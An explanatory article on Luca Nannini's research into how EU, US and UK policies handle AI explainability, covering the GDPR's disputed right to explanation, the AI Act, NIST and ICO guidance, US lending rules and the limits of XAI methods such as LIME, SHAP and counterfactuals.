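# Luca Nannini's critique of explainability requirements in AI policy

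## Who is Luca Nannini, and what are explainability requirements?

Luca Nannini researches explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, and the European rules that govern these systems. His central claim is that laws and policies require companies to explain their AI systems without specifying what they must explain, to whom, or how well. Companies can therefore choose an explanation that satisfies a regulator but doesn't help someone whose application the system rejected.

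An explainability requirement here means any rule that obliges or urges the makers and users of an AI system to explain how it works or why it produced a particular result. Some of these rules are binding law, while others are in government guidance or technical standards. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) surveyed all three kinds across the EU, the US and the UK.

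### Career

Nannini came to the subject from the humanities. His profile at the University of Twente, which he visited as a doctoral student, lists a bachelor's degree in humanities from Florence (2017) and a master's from Aarhus (2019) in cognitive semiotics, roughly the study of how minds make meaning out of signs. He then took one of eleven doctoral posts in NL4XAI, a training network that the EU funded to develop AI systems able to explain themselves in ordinary language.

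Nannini did an industrial doctorate at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain while working in Madrid as a data analyst for the IT company Minsait. According to *NL4XAI* (2023), a project page from Minsait's parent company, Indra, the firm's part was to train one researcher to build a framework for explainability and ethics and apply it to process mining. Process mining uses the event logs of an organisation's computer systems to reconstruct how its work is actually done, such as how an invoice gets paid or how a patient reaches surgery.

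Nannini defended the thesis, *Explainability in Process Mining: A Framework for Improved Decision-Making* (2024), on 22 November 2024, according to *PhD Defense* (2024), an announcement from his research centre, CiTIUS. Much of the thesis concerns a gap between research and use. Nannini reviewed 45 studies that applied explanation techniques to process mining and found that only about a third had built the explanations into a tool or demonstration that anyone could try. He makes a similar complaint about the law, writing in the summary that the EU's AI Act demands extensive documentation from providers but leaves loopholes around any concrete standard of explanation that would benefit the people who use the systems every day.

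He now works at Piccadilly Labs, his first listed affiliation in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), and keeps a link with the Santiago centre. He also now helps develop AI standards as well as criticising policy from outside. His profile with StandICT.eu, a fellowship programme for standards experts, lists him as a project leader on a European standard meant to support the AI Act (StandICT.eu, *Luca Nannini*).

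### The vocabulary

People who write AI standards disagree about what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean, which Nannini and colleagues see as part of the problem. Nannini and colleagues define explainability as the ability to communicate useful information about how a complex algorithm works, and interpretability as how far a person can directly understand the way a system turns inputs into outputs. Explainability therefore always involves a recipient, and the same explanation of a system may be useful to an engineer but not to a customer.

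A small credit-scoring model shows the difference. Suppose a bank computes a score as

score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × years in current job

where b is a fixed starting value and each w is a weight that the bank has estimated from past loans. Anyone who can multiply can see what each item contributed to a given score. The model is interpretable as it stands. A neural network with thousands or millions of weights, each feeding into others, offers no such reading, although its designers can inspect every number in it.

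Explainable AI (XAI) covers both building models that people can understand from the start and finding ways to explain models that they can't. A post-hoc explanation is of the second kind, and comes from applying a separate method to a model that is not understandable in itself. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of one case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those results. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, divide the output among the input features by averaging what each feature adds when it joins different combinations of the others. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have produced a different result. All of these explanations are estimates of what the model did, so they can be wrong.

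### One refused loan, three explanations

A bank might score loan applications with a neural network and refuse one because of its score. In an example from datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, an XAI tool attributes 38 per cent of such a refusal to job stability, 32 per cent to current debt and 23 per cent to payment history. Whether these figures explain anything depends on the reader. Nannini and colleagues distinguish readers by their purposes. A developer wants to debug the model, an auditor has to judge whether it is ready for use, and the person subject to the decision may want to contest it or do better next time.

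The developer can use the figures as a starting point for investigation. A weight of 38 per cent on job stability might be sensible, or it might mean that the network treats every blank field in the employment history as unemployment. To find out, the developer needs other cases to compare, access to the training data, and technical detail that would overwhelm other people.

An auditor can learn very little from a single refusal. They need data from thousands of applications to check how often the system refuses people who would have repaid, whether it does so more often for one group than for another, and whether the XAI tool's percentages match what the network does. Much of this work is statistics and record-keeping, and some of it does not require looking inside the network.

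The percentages show how much weight each factor had, but not whether it helped or hurt the application or how much it would have to change, so the applicant can't tell whether another year in the same job would be enough. They also don't show whether the bank's file contains a missed payment that never happened. A counterfactual, such as that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had €3,000 less debt, would be more useful, together with the facts about the applicant that the bank relied on.

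A law that only requires the decision to be "explainable" does not specify which of these the bank must provide. The bank could give the applicant a technical document suited to the developer, or give the auditor a simple paragraph suited to the applicant, and claim to have complied.

### His views in 2022

Nannini held some of these views before the policy review. In *5 Q's for Luca Nannini, Explainable AI researcher*, Mueller interviewed him for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in April 2022, when Nannini was still a doctoral student. Nannini said that transparency does not guarantee that relevant information reaches anyone. Users can be overwhelmed by detail, misread an ambiguous signal, or trust an explanation because a machine produced it. He recommended that designers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation by working out what is relevant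 to the listener and being brief.

He also doubted that opening the black box is always necessary. He pointed out that a plain linear regression is good enough for many problems, and that where a complex model is needed, there may be other provable grounds for trust, such as reporting on data and model quality and monitoring after release. He cited scholars who want AI validated through trials, as drugs are. This is in some tension with his later complaint that policymakers care more about managing risk than about giving users explanations. The loan example suggests a way to reconcile the two, since good validation may be all an auditor needs, but an applicant cannot use a report on average model quality to contest a refusal.

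Nannini called looking at individual neurons "quite unfeasible, if not completely useless". He argued that the behaviour of a complex system is not the sum of its parts, and that seeing a neuron activate does not reveal why it did so or what it would do in the next version of the model. Researchers have since learned to identify meaningful patterns inside large models, most of them spread across many neurons, but as of late 2026 they still cannot fully explain how such a model works.

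Mueller's last question was about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. Nannini said that people who speculate about its arrival are unconsciously engaging in technological determinism, the assumption that AI's path is unstoppable whatever societies decide. He wondered whether, even with such a system, people would need an explanation of its architecture more than they would need to hold its maintainers accountable.

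### The GDPR and the disputed right to explanation

Two EU laws carry most of the argument from here on. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. No article in it bears the title "right to explanation". The dispute is about what several provisions amount to when a lawyer reads them together:

- Articles 13 and 14 oblige an organisation that collects or obtains personal data to tell people if it makes automated decisions about them, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences they can expect.
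- Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later.
- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has consented or a contract makes the automation necessary. In those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.
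- Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, repeats these safeguards and adds "an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman asserted in 2016 that the GDPR creates a right to explanation, and the press repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, in which they distinguished two kinds of explanation. A company can explain how a system works in general before any decision is made, but it can explain a specific decision only afterwards. In their example of credit scoring, the general explanation covers the types of data the system considers and what lenders do with the score, while the specific one covers an applicant's score, the data behind it and the weight of each item. They argued that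 the GDPR grants only the general kind, a "right to be informed". An earlier draft had included wording that would have granted more, but legislators left it out of the binding text, apparently on purpose. They added that even a right to the specific kind would be narrow, because a token human signature might be enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, answered that both camps had overlooked the most relevant words. Articles 13 to 15 concern the rights of the person whose data it is, so they argued that the information must be meaningful to a layperson. They proposed a functional test, under which the information must at least allow people to use their other rights. For example, a refused applicant would have to understand the decision well enough to tell whether they have a discrimination claim.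 They deliberately did not prescribe a format, to avoid ruling out complex models that a company can usefully explain in some other way. On the "solely" problem, they noted that Europe's data protection authorities had already said in draft guidelines that token human involvement does not count.

Selbst and Powles seem to have the stronger textual argument, since it is hard to see how information about a system's logic could be meaningful to a refused applicant without bearing on the refusal. The authorities' own guidance was less decisive. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) reported that they told companies to find simple ways of conveying "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision", without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. The "or" allows both readings. The EU's Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in a case about a customer whom a mobile operator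 had refused after an automated credit check. It held that Article 15 entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that providing a formula is not enough.

From the start, more sceptical scholars accepted that some right to explanation might exist but doubted that it would help. Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that the law is unclear about when the right applies, and that the explanations computer scientists can produce may not be the "meaningful information" the law requires. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which individuals receive information but only the illusion of a remedy.

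Nannini moved towards this position. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the EU's public summary of the NL4XAI network, assumes that Europeans have a right to explanations, and in the 2022 interview he too called the right "enshrined in GDPR". A year later, Nannini and colleagues described the matter as contested. They borrowed the language of illusory remedy to object that the GDPR sets no baseline for what type of explanation is required or how much is sufficient.

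### The AI Act's tiers and roles

Whereas the GDPR starts from personal data, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) starts from the AI system and sets requirements according to the risk it poses. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet the strictest requirements. They include software that screens job applicants and software that assesses creditworthiness, such as the bank's neural network. A third group, which includes chatbots and generators of synthetic images, has lighter disclosure requirements, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or its output. The Act leaves most other systems largely alone, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

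The duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells the scoring network to the bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and Nannini and colleagues stress that each has its own obligations. A bank that builds the network for itself holds both roles. Banks more commonly buy the network, in which case the bank has to write the refusal letter but may know little about how the model works, while the firm that understands the model has never met the applicant.

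## What did the 2023 review find wrong with explainability policies?

Nannini and colleagues reviewed AI policy in the EU, the US and the UK while the AI Act was still a draft. They concluded that policymakers had mostly not taken in what researchers had learned about explanations. Governments kept calling for explainable AI, but only in broad terms. They also treated explanation mainly as a tool for managing risk, and much less as something companies owe to the people their systems affect.

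### How the review worked

Nannini and his co-authors collected documents dated from 2018 onward from the websites of governments and standards bodies, using the latest version of each. They sorted them into communications (public statements of strategy), reports, regulations and standards, and left out texts in which "explanation" only meant one person justifying business conduct to another. They used thematic analysis to identify recurring ideas, including related ones such as transparency and trustworthiness. They then did a gap analysis, comparing the policies' assumptions with research findings in machine learning, human-computer interaction and ethics.

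The review's appendix lists 32 communications, reports and regulations (12 from the EU, 10 from the US and 10 from the UK). A second table covers standards, many of them unfinished. Seven of the 32 are regulations, and only three of those were in force: the GDPR, the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 and a US law that organises federal AI research. The review is therefore mostly about what governments were planning and recommending. It doesn't count how many documents share each theme, so its findings are best judged from individual texts.

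### The EU: the Council's draft of the AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required high-risk systems to be sufficiently transparent and to come with understandable instructions about their capabilities and limits. During 2022, committees of the European Parliament pushed for stronger requirements. The Legal Affairs Committee wanted an explicit right to an explanation of the decision-making procedure, the main parameters and the input data, with access to the courts.

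The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own version in November 2022 and included none of this. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Council narrowed the general transparency duty in Article 13 to specific items, such as instructions with illustrative examples, guidance on reading the system's logs, and figures on how the system behaves towards particular groups. They found that the Council had also changed interpreting a system from a requirement to a possibility in Article 14, on human oversight. They concluded that the Council had shifted the emphasis from users' demands for explanation to traceability and oversight.

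In the draft, "user" meant the organisation operating the system, such as the bank in the loan example, so even the Commission's stronger wording would have given the refused applicant nothing directly. The Council's list of items is also more specific than a demand for "sufficient" transparency, and the authors call for specificity elsewhere in the review. They describe the Council's text as the final draft, but it was one side's negotiating position, and the Act adopted in 2024 does contain a right to explanation.

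### The US: NIST's papers and its framework

The US government did a great deal to create the research field. Its defence research agency, DARPA, announced the first funding programme for explainable AI in 2016, and in 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two detailed papers. *Psychological Foundations* (NISTIR 8367) separated interpretation, which helps policymakers and general users, from explanation, which helps developers to debug. *Four Principles* (NISTIR 8312) called for systems that supply explanations, make them meaningful to the recipient and accurate about the underlying process, and signal the limits of their own knowledge. (The review's main text swaps the two report numbers, though its bibliography has them right.)

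Little of this appears in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations published in January 2023. The framework lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, notes that they can conflict with accuracy or privacy, and refers readers to the earlier papers. Nannini and colleagues found that it neither described methods in detail nor set requirements for particular users or contexts. The practical half of the framework covers explainability under a single item, Measure 2.9, as one of the properties to check when evaluating a system.

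NIST may have put the detail elsewhere. O'Shaughnessy (2023), writing at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, expected the framework to come with a detailed playbook on how to explain, validate and document models. But an organisation can adopt the framework without reading the playbook or the papers.

### The UK: detailed guidance that nobody has to follow

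The UK had the most thorough guidance of the three. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. Nannini and colleagues describe it as the first comprehensive technical report on AI explainability from any government. It has separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and management. *Part 2* covers how to choose types of explanation for a given use, apply supplementary tools to a black-box system, and deliver the result to the person concerned.

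A bank that followed all this would have a fairly good idea of what to write to its refused applicant. However, the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* says the guidance is "not a statutory code of practice". The bank must still comply with data protection law, but it can ignore the guidance and try to comply in some other way.

### From vague terms to ethics-washing

The review's main argument starts with policymakers' inconsistent vocabulary. They switch between "AI", "machine learning" and "automated decision-making" without settling which systems they mean, and they write "end-users" without making clear whether these people operate a system or receive an explanation. Even careful documents conflict, as NIST's psychological paper associates explanation with developers, while Nannini and colleagues define explainability by what it communicates to any recipient. Researchers haven't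 agreed on what makes an explanation good either, so a developer told to make a system explainable has no settled procedure to follow.

Even if a law named the recipient and purpose of an explanation, the company would still need a method that works, and the available ones are specific to particular kinds of data, task and algorithm. Most research concerns deep learning, although many organisations still rely on older kinds of model. Where a method does exist, its explanations may be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the model does. In an experiment that the review cites, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. Some explanation methods still highlighted much the same parts of the picture, although the model no longer contained anything it had learned.

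Developers can also manipulate explanations, as a dishonest lender could do to hide discrimination. Slack and colleagues, whom the review cites, built discriminatory models that detected the altered copies of an input that LIME relies on and did not discriminate on those copies, so LIME attributed the models' decisions to harmless features.

Honest developers face a different problem because explanation methods disagree. O'Shaughnessy reports that data scientists have no reliable rule for choosing between conflicting explanations and tend to favour methods that are recent, seem well grounded in theory or fit their own intuition. Counterfactual methods also disagree, according to research cited in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). One method might point the refused applicant towards paying off debt, and another towards staying longer in the same job.

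Later work has not solved these problems. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) again lists poor robustness and faithfulness among the limitations of explanation tools. In the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly say that standardised metrics for evaluating explanations are still needed. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR, refers readers to the 2023 review for the technical shortcomings. It advises using explanations with care, since the risks are not necessarily a reason to do without them.

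Even a faithful explanation can mislead its reader. Nannini and colleagues cite studies in which people misinterpreted explanations, accepted those that confirmed what they already believed, or overestimated how well they understood a system. *The context of AI transformation*, a study of how people judge the ethics of AI, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's advice even when it was wrong. This is a problem for policies that rely on explanations to support human oversight, because a loan officer who sees a tidy list of percentages next to a refusal may be less inclined to question the decision.

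Providers also have incentives not to explain their systems well. Explanations take time and computing power, can reduce accuracy or expose private data, and may give a customer evidence to use in court. If the law lets providers design their own explanations, as Nannini and his co-authors thought Article 13 did, an uninterested provider will choose whatever is easiest. They expected some providers to go further and engage in ethics-washing, claiming to follow ethical principles without changing their practice. A company could explain only the parts of its system that look good, or describe the system so vaguely that the applicant has nothing to act on. It could also choose whichever code of ethics suits it best.

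The evidence about incentives is weaker than the evidence for the other steps. The experiments on unfaithful methods are direct evidence, and the studies of misled readers observed real people. For incentives, the review relies largely on research into why companies neglect fairness, which it says carries over easily to explainability. That is plausible, but the review doesn't document a company that used a weak explanation to get past a regulator.

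### Can a rule be both flexible and specific?

Nannini and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Policymakers should define their terms, including the purpose of an explanation and the person it is for.
- They should recognise that explainability is complex, unsettled and easy to game, and write rules that can adapt to new research while staying specific enough to enforce.
- Policy and research should inform each other, which may mean that researchers work less on making AI efficient and more on neglected types of explanation.
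- Rules should anticipate newer systems such as generative models, which can produce explanations that are not factual.

The second recommendation has two competing aims, and the paper contains no sample clause to show how a legislator might meet both. American lending law already provided an example. As O'Shaughnessy recounts, Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating. Under Regulation B, the detailed rules that implement it, a lender that refuses credit must give a "statement of specific reasons". The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered and include every principal one. According to the official notes, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

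Regulation B specifies what the applicant receives but lets the bank choose how to work it out, which is probably why it has outlasted several generations of credit models. One method in the notes is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the average applicant gets 40 points for income and 30 for years in the current job, while the refused applicant got 38 and 12. The gaps are 2 and 18, so the bank would list length of employment first.

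In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, said that lenders could not use the excuse that their models were too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough. The review's 32 documents include none of this, perhaps because Nannini and his coauthors were looking for recent documents about AI. As a result, the review makes US regulation look looser than it was, at least for loans. How much the rule helps applicants is unclear. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at one lender who believes that it makes developers think twice about which variables they use, but also cites analysts who find that refusal notices rarely give people anything they can act on.

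O'Shaughnessy's other cases suggest that policymakers sometimes have good reasons to stay vague. In non-binding guidance on model risk, US banking regulators recommend that independent staff challenge each model with a variety of tests. Explanation tools suit this approach because no single result has to be conclusive. In Colorado, a 2021 law against unfair discrimination in insurance left the details to a state regulator that supervises hundreds of insurers with a small staff. The regulator was unlikely to have the capacity to judge technical explanations, so early discussion centred on testing outcomes for racial disparities.

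Idaho's legislators reached transparency by compromise. A 2019 bill on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss trial originally demanded that they be "free from bias", and it barely got out of committee. Once its sponsor had reduced it to opening the tools' data and documents to public inspection, it passed almost unanimously. More than three years later, O'Shaughnessy could not establish whether it had changed anything. (The fifth case, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, concerns evidence in court.)

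O'Shaughnessy concludes that explanation techniques are often too complex for regulators to evaluate, too uncertain for pass-or-fail rules, and too limited, because they explain only a small part of a system. He agrees with Nannini and colleagues that any explainability requirement should name its audience and purpose. He also found that many policymakers knew little about explanation research, but he doesn't think their ignorance is the whole problem. His account is more convincing on this point, because even with a better definition of "explainability", Colorado's regulator would have lacked the staff to check explanations.

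Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only three jurisdictions and that many of their texts were drafts. The geographical limit probably matters less. O'Shaughnessy cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. Shenzhen's recommendation that explanations be "conducive to public understanding" is as vague as anything in the review. The reliance on drafts is a bigger problem, because several of the texts soon changed or disappeared.

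### What became of the US and UK texts

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required American companies to assess the impact of their automated decisions and to tell people which features had contributed to those decisions. The bill lapsed before the review appeared, when that Congress ended in January 2023, and its sponsors introduced new versions in 2023 and 2025. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) promised explanations that are "clear, timely, understandable, and accessible". According to the review, it partly made up for the neglect of civil rights elsewhere in US policy. The Blueprint never had legal force, and it disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025. NIST's framework remains voluntary.

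In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions on automated decisions and added safeguards, including clearer rights to human review and to contest the result. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, dates these changes to 5 February 2026. The ICO put its 2020 guidance under review and consulted on new draft guidance on automated decisions until 29 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO's draft advises organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works". This advice fits the review's concern about recipients who cannot use the explanations they are given.

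The UK guidance may also gain the legal weight it lacked. *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*, a page from the compliance firm GDPR Local, reports that regulations made in 2026 require the ICO to produce a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. If the code keeps the detail of the ICO's earlier guidance, it would address much of the review's complaint about the UK.

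### The same scrutiny for researchers

Researchers, like policymakers, sometimes invoke explainability loosely. In *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024) examined how seriously explainable AI (XAI) researchers take the ethics they often cite as a reason for their work. They searched Scopus for papers combining XAI terms with ethical ones and found 410. After screening titles and abstracts, they had 237 to read in full. They then removed 143 papers that did not deal with XAI and ethics together and 17 surveys, leaving 77.

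Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They scored each paper from 1 to 5 on both the depth of its ethical discussion and its focus on ethics, noted whether it used a specific ethical theory, and assigned it to one of five categories.

| Category | How the paper treats ethics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mentions it in passing | 29 | 37.7% |
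| B | Discusses principles such as fairness without analysing them | 21 | 27.3% |
| C | Analyses ethical issues without linking them to the design of a tool | 12 | 15.6% |
| D | Proposes a tool informed by ethics, but with a loosely argued connection | 9 | 11.7% |
| E | Builds ethical analysis into the design or assessment of a tool | 6 | 7.8% |

Almost two-thirds of the papers fall into categories A and B. These papers typically mention ethics in the abstract or introduction without connecting it to the method they propose. One of the six papers in category E, by Amann and colleagues, uses the four principles of biomedical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) to assess whether AI systems that advise doctors should be explainable. Nannini and colleagues compare the superficial majority to corporate ethics initiatives, which use ethics to legitimise what people were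 already doing.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. The coding involved judgement, and the article discusses one paper, on moral decisions in human-machine teams, under both D and E. The search covered only work in English since 2016 and could miss authors who write about "responsible AI" without using the word "ethics". The authors concede that AI journals may not leave room for long philosophical discussion. A paper on a faster way to compute Shapley values may not need a theory of ethics unless its authors claim an ethical benefit.

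Nannini and Huyskes (2025), in *Nullius in explanans*, moved from criticism to proposing a remedy. The title adapts the Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". They used a literature review and thematic analysis to catalogue ways explanations can go wrong. The technical risks concern robustness, fairness and the difficulty of evaluating explanations. The contextual risks include security breaches, unclear accountability, poor reception by the people who get the explanation, and wider cognitive and social harms.

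To deal with these risks, they propose a layered risk assessment, with strategies at each layer for intervening in an XAI system, managing it and documenting it within an organisation. This treats the explanation tool as a system that itself needs checking, which follows from the evidence on unfaithful methods. But they describe the framework as theoretical and illustrate it only with a conceptual case study, so nobody yet knows whether it would catch a misleading explanation in practice. It also relies on organisations to examine themselves. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, criticises such arrangements because the developer supplies the information, judges it and decides what to do about it, and no outsider can force a change.

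## What do EU laws require companies to explain, and to whom?

EU law lets regulators look inside AI systems, but it mostly leaves companies to decide how to explain a system to the people it affects. Nannini, Alonso-Moral and colleagues' *Operationalizing Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the European Union Regulatory Ecosystem* (2024), an article in IEEE Intelligent Systems, suggests this in its comparison of provisions from five EU texts. Nannini and his colleagues are less critical of legislators here than in the 2023 review. They agree that EU law has no single meaning for explainability, but attribute this to the need to balance citizens' rights, business secrecy and innovation rather than to a lack of expertise.

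### Mapping five laws

The authors searched EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, for binding texts on data, AI and online platforms, and kept those with provisions on algorithmic transparency or explainability. These included the GDPR, the AI Act and the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. They also included the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and wider risks to society, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which stops the largest platforms from abusing their position. The authors also read two laws on data sharing but treated them as peripheral.

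Several researchers then coded each provision by what the company has to explain. "Data" covers what goes into a system and what comes out, "process" covers its architecture and capabilities, and "business" covers the choices behind its design and its effects on people. The coders distinguished explicit requirements from ones that the wording only suggests. They also recorded who gives the explanation, who receives it and who has to interpret the system. Four of the table's fourteen rows look like this:

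| Provision | Data | Process | Business | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Explicit | Provider explains to user |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Explicit | Explicit | None | Provider interprets |
| AI Act, Article 68c (now 86) | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Provider explains to user |
| DSA, Article 72 | Explicit | Explicit | Ambiguous | Provider explains to auditor |

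Users receive the explanation in six of the table's rows, and auditors receive it in another six. Only Article 68c, the AI Act's individual right to an explanation, explicitly covers data, process and business choices together.

The GDPR row seems inconsistent with the rest of the article. It marks business choices as explicit, but the authors conclude in the text that a person probably gets information only about their personal data, not the system's rationale or the business choices behind it. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on Article 15 was more favourable to the individual than they expected.

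The roles are also too coarse. "Provider" combines the firm that develops a system with the organisation that uses it, so it doesn't show when one has to inform the other. "User" means a customer, a claimant or a person whose data the system processes, so a recruiter who works with hiring software every day has no column.

### An auditor inspects hiring software

Nannini and colleagues illustrate these provisions with a hypothetical online platform that advertises jobs and screens applicants with AI, a high-risk use under the AI Act. An auditor acting for the European Commission or a national authority might want to know whether the platform recommends some jobs less often to certain groups. The DSA lets the Commission examine the databases and algorithms of very large platforms and demand explanations of them.

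One technique the authors suggest is a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

score = b + f₁(experience) + f₂(test result) + f₃(gap in employment)

This is like the simple credit-scoring formula, except that each weight is a curve. An auditor can plot f₃ to see how many points a two-year gap takes off, then ask whether this disadvantages people who took parental leave. But the method works directly only if the company built its software as a GAM. If the software is a deep neural network, a GAM can at best approximate it.

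The auditor could also test counterfactuals by shortening the employment gap in thousands of applicant profiles, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting how many rejections become invitations. The authors warn that such tests assume features can change independently. Someone with a shorter gap would usually also have more experience, so the altered profiles may not resemble real applicants.

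Trade secrets should give the company little reason to withhold information from an auditor, who keeps what they see confidential and has legal powers to demand it. It is therefore odd that the paper recommends GAMs partly because they protect the model's raw parameters. Other applicants' privacy is a stronger reason, since the GDPR requires the company to keep their data secure. The paper mentions techniques that let several parties run an audit without exposing raw data, but these are hard to coordinate, especially for small organisations. The auditor appears to decide how much explanation is enough.

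### A rejected applicant asks why

An applicant could ask how the software contributed to the rejection, which factors mattered most, and which data the company used. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act text they analysed does not make clear what "input data" and "main parameters" cover. "Input data" could mean the applicant's own details or the data used to train the system. "Main parameters" could mean the most influential features, but engineers use "parameters" for a model's internal weights, which would not help an applicant understand the rejection.

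The paper calls LIME's simple linear approximations intuitive. Shapley values can also handle more complicated relationships between features. Suppose the software gives an average applicant 50 points and the rejected one 30. Counting only the rejected applicant's experience would give 44, and counting only their employment gap would give 40. Experience therefore lowers the score by 6 points if it is counted first (50 to 44) and by 10 if it is counted second (40 to 30), an average of 8. The gap lowers it by 10 or 14 points, an average of 12. The two averages add up to the whole 20-point difference.

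According to the paper, Shapley methods require the company to disclose how the model works overall, which could reveal intellectual property. This doesn't seem true in general, because the company can do the calculation itself by running the model on different inputs, and the applicant needs to see only the 8 and the 12. A competitor who collected enough explanations might begin to reconstruct the model, but that is also true of LIME.

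An interactive counterfactual tool would let applicants try out changes to their profile before reapplying, but it is also the easiest option to exploit. If applicants discover that a keyword raises their score, some will add it whether or not it is true. The authors recommend access controls and differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. They also want companies to test explanations with different groups of users before relying on them. The AI Act's right to an explanation has exceptions where other EU or national law restricts disclosure.

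### The lawsuit, and the directive that never came

In the article's third setting, a group of applicants sues because the software discriminates. They want to know which features the model uses and how heavily it weighs them. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have allowed a court to order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system, and the EU's trade secrets directive would have guided how much should stay confidential.

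It would also have helped the applicants prove causation, which is hard when nobody outside the company can see how the system works. They would have needed to show that the company broke a relevant duty, such as the AI Act's transparency requirements, that this fault probably influenced the software's output, and that the output caused their loss. The court would then have presumed a causal link between the fault and the output, unless the company rebutted it. The company could have argued that whoever operated the software had ignored its instructions.

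This gives companies a reason to avoid explanation tools. If the hiring platform stores Shapley values for every applicant, and they show that employment gaps lower women's scores far more than men's, those records could help claimants prove discrimination. Without them, the claimants would have to infer it from hiring outcomes. Nannini and colleagues give no example of a company that avoided the tools for this reason, and they also advise companies to use explanations to check for unfairness before anyone sues. They think a GAM might serve a defendant well because it can provide evidence of compliance without exposing the full model. Counterfactuals could do the same by showing that changing a protected characteristic leaves the decision unchanged, although a model can still discriminate through other features that correlate with that characteristic.

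The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Claimants therefore get neither the special disclosure order nor the presumption of causality. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and provides for disclosure of evidence. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone who lost a job opportunity.

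Rejected applicants can still rely on EU equality law, which the article's lawsuit scenario largely leaves out. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In the *Meister* case (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court could take into account a refusal to disclose any information. An employer that cannot explain its software may therefore be in a worse position than one that can. But it is difficult for an applicant to establish the initial facts without seeing inside the system.

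### Do the suggested techniques fit the AI Act?

The 2024 article recommends techniques by judgement, without testing them. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to make the choice more systematic in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They took more than 100 explanation algorithms from 30 surveys and kept those that appeared in at least ten surveys. They then scored each remaining algorithm from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A legal expert on the team identified which properties each relevant article of the AI Act requires, so that the team could combine the scores into a measure of how promising an algorithm is for that article.

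Their scores for the techniques in the hiring example differ sharply. SHAP is the standard tool for calculating Shapley values, and DiCE generates counterfactuals.

| Property | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that influenced the result | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Misses no relevant features | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stays stable when inputs barely change | 1 | 4 | 1 |
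| Resists manipulation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses few features | 3 | 3 | 4 |
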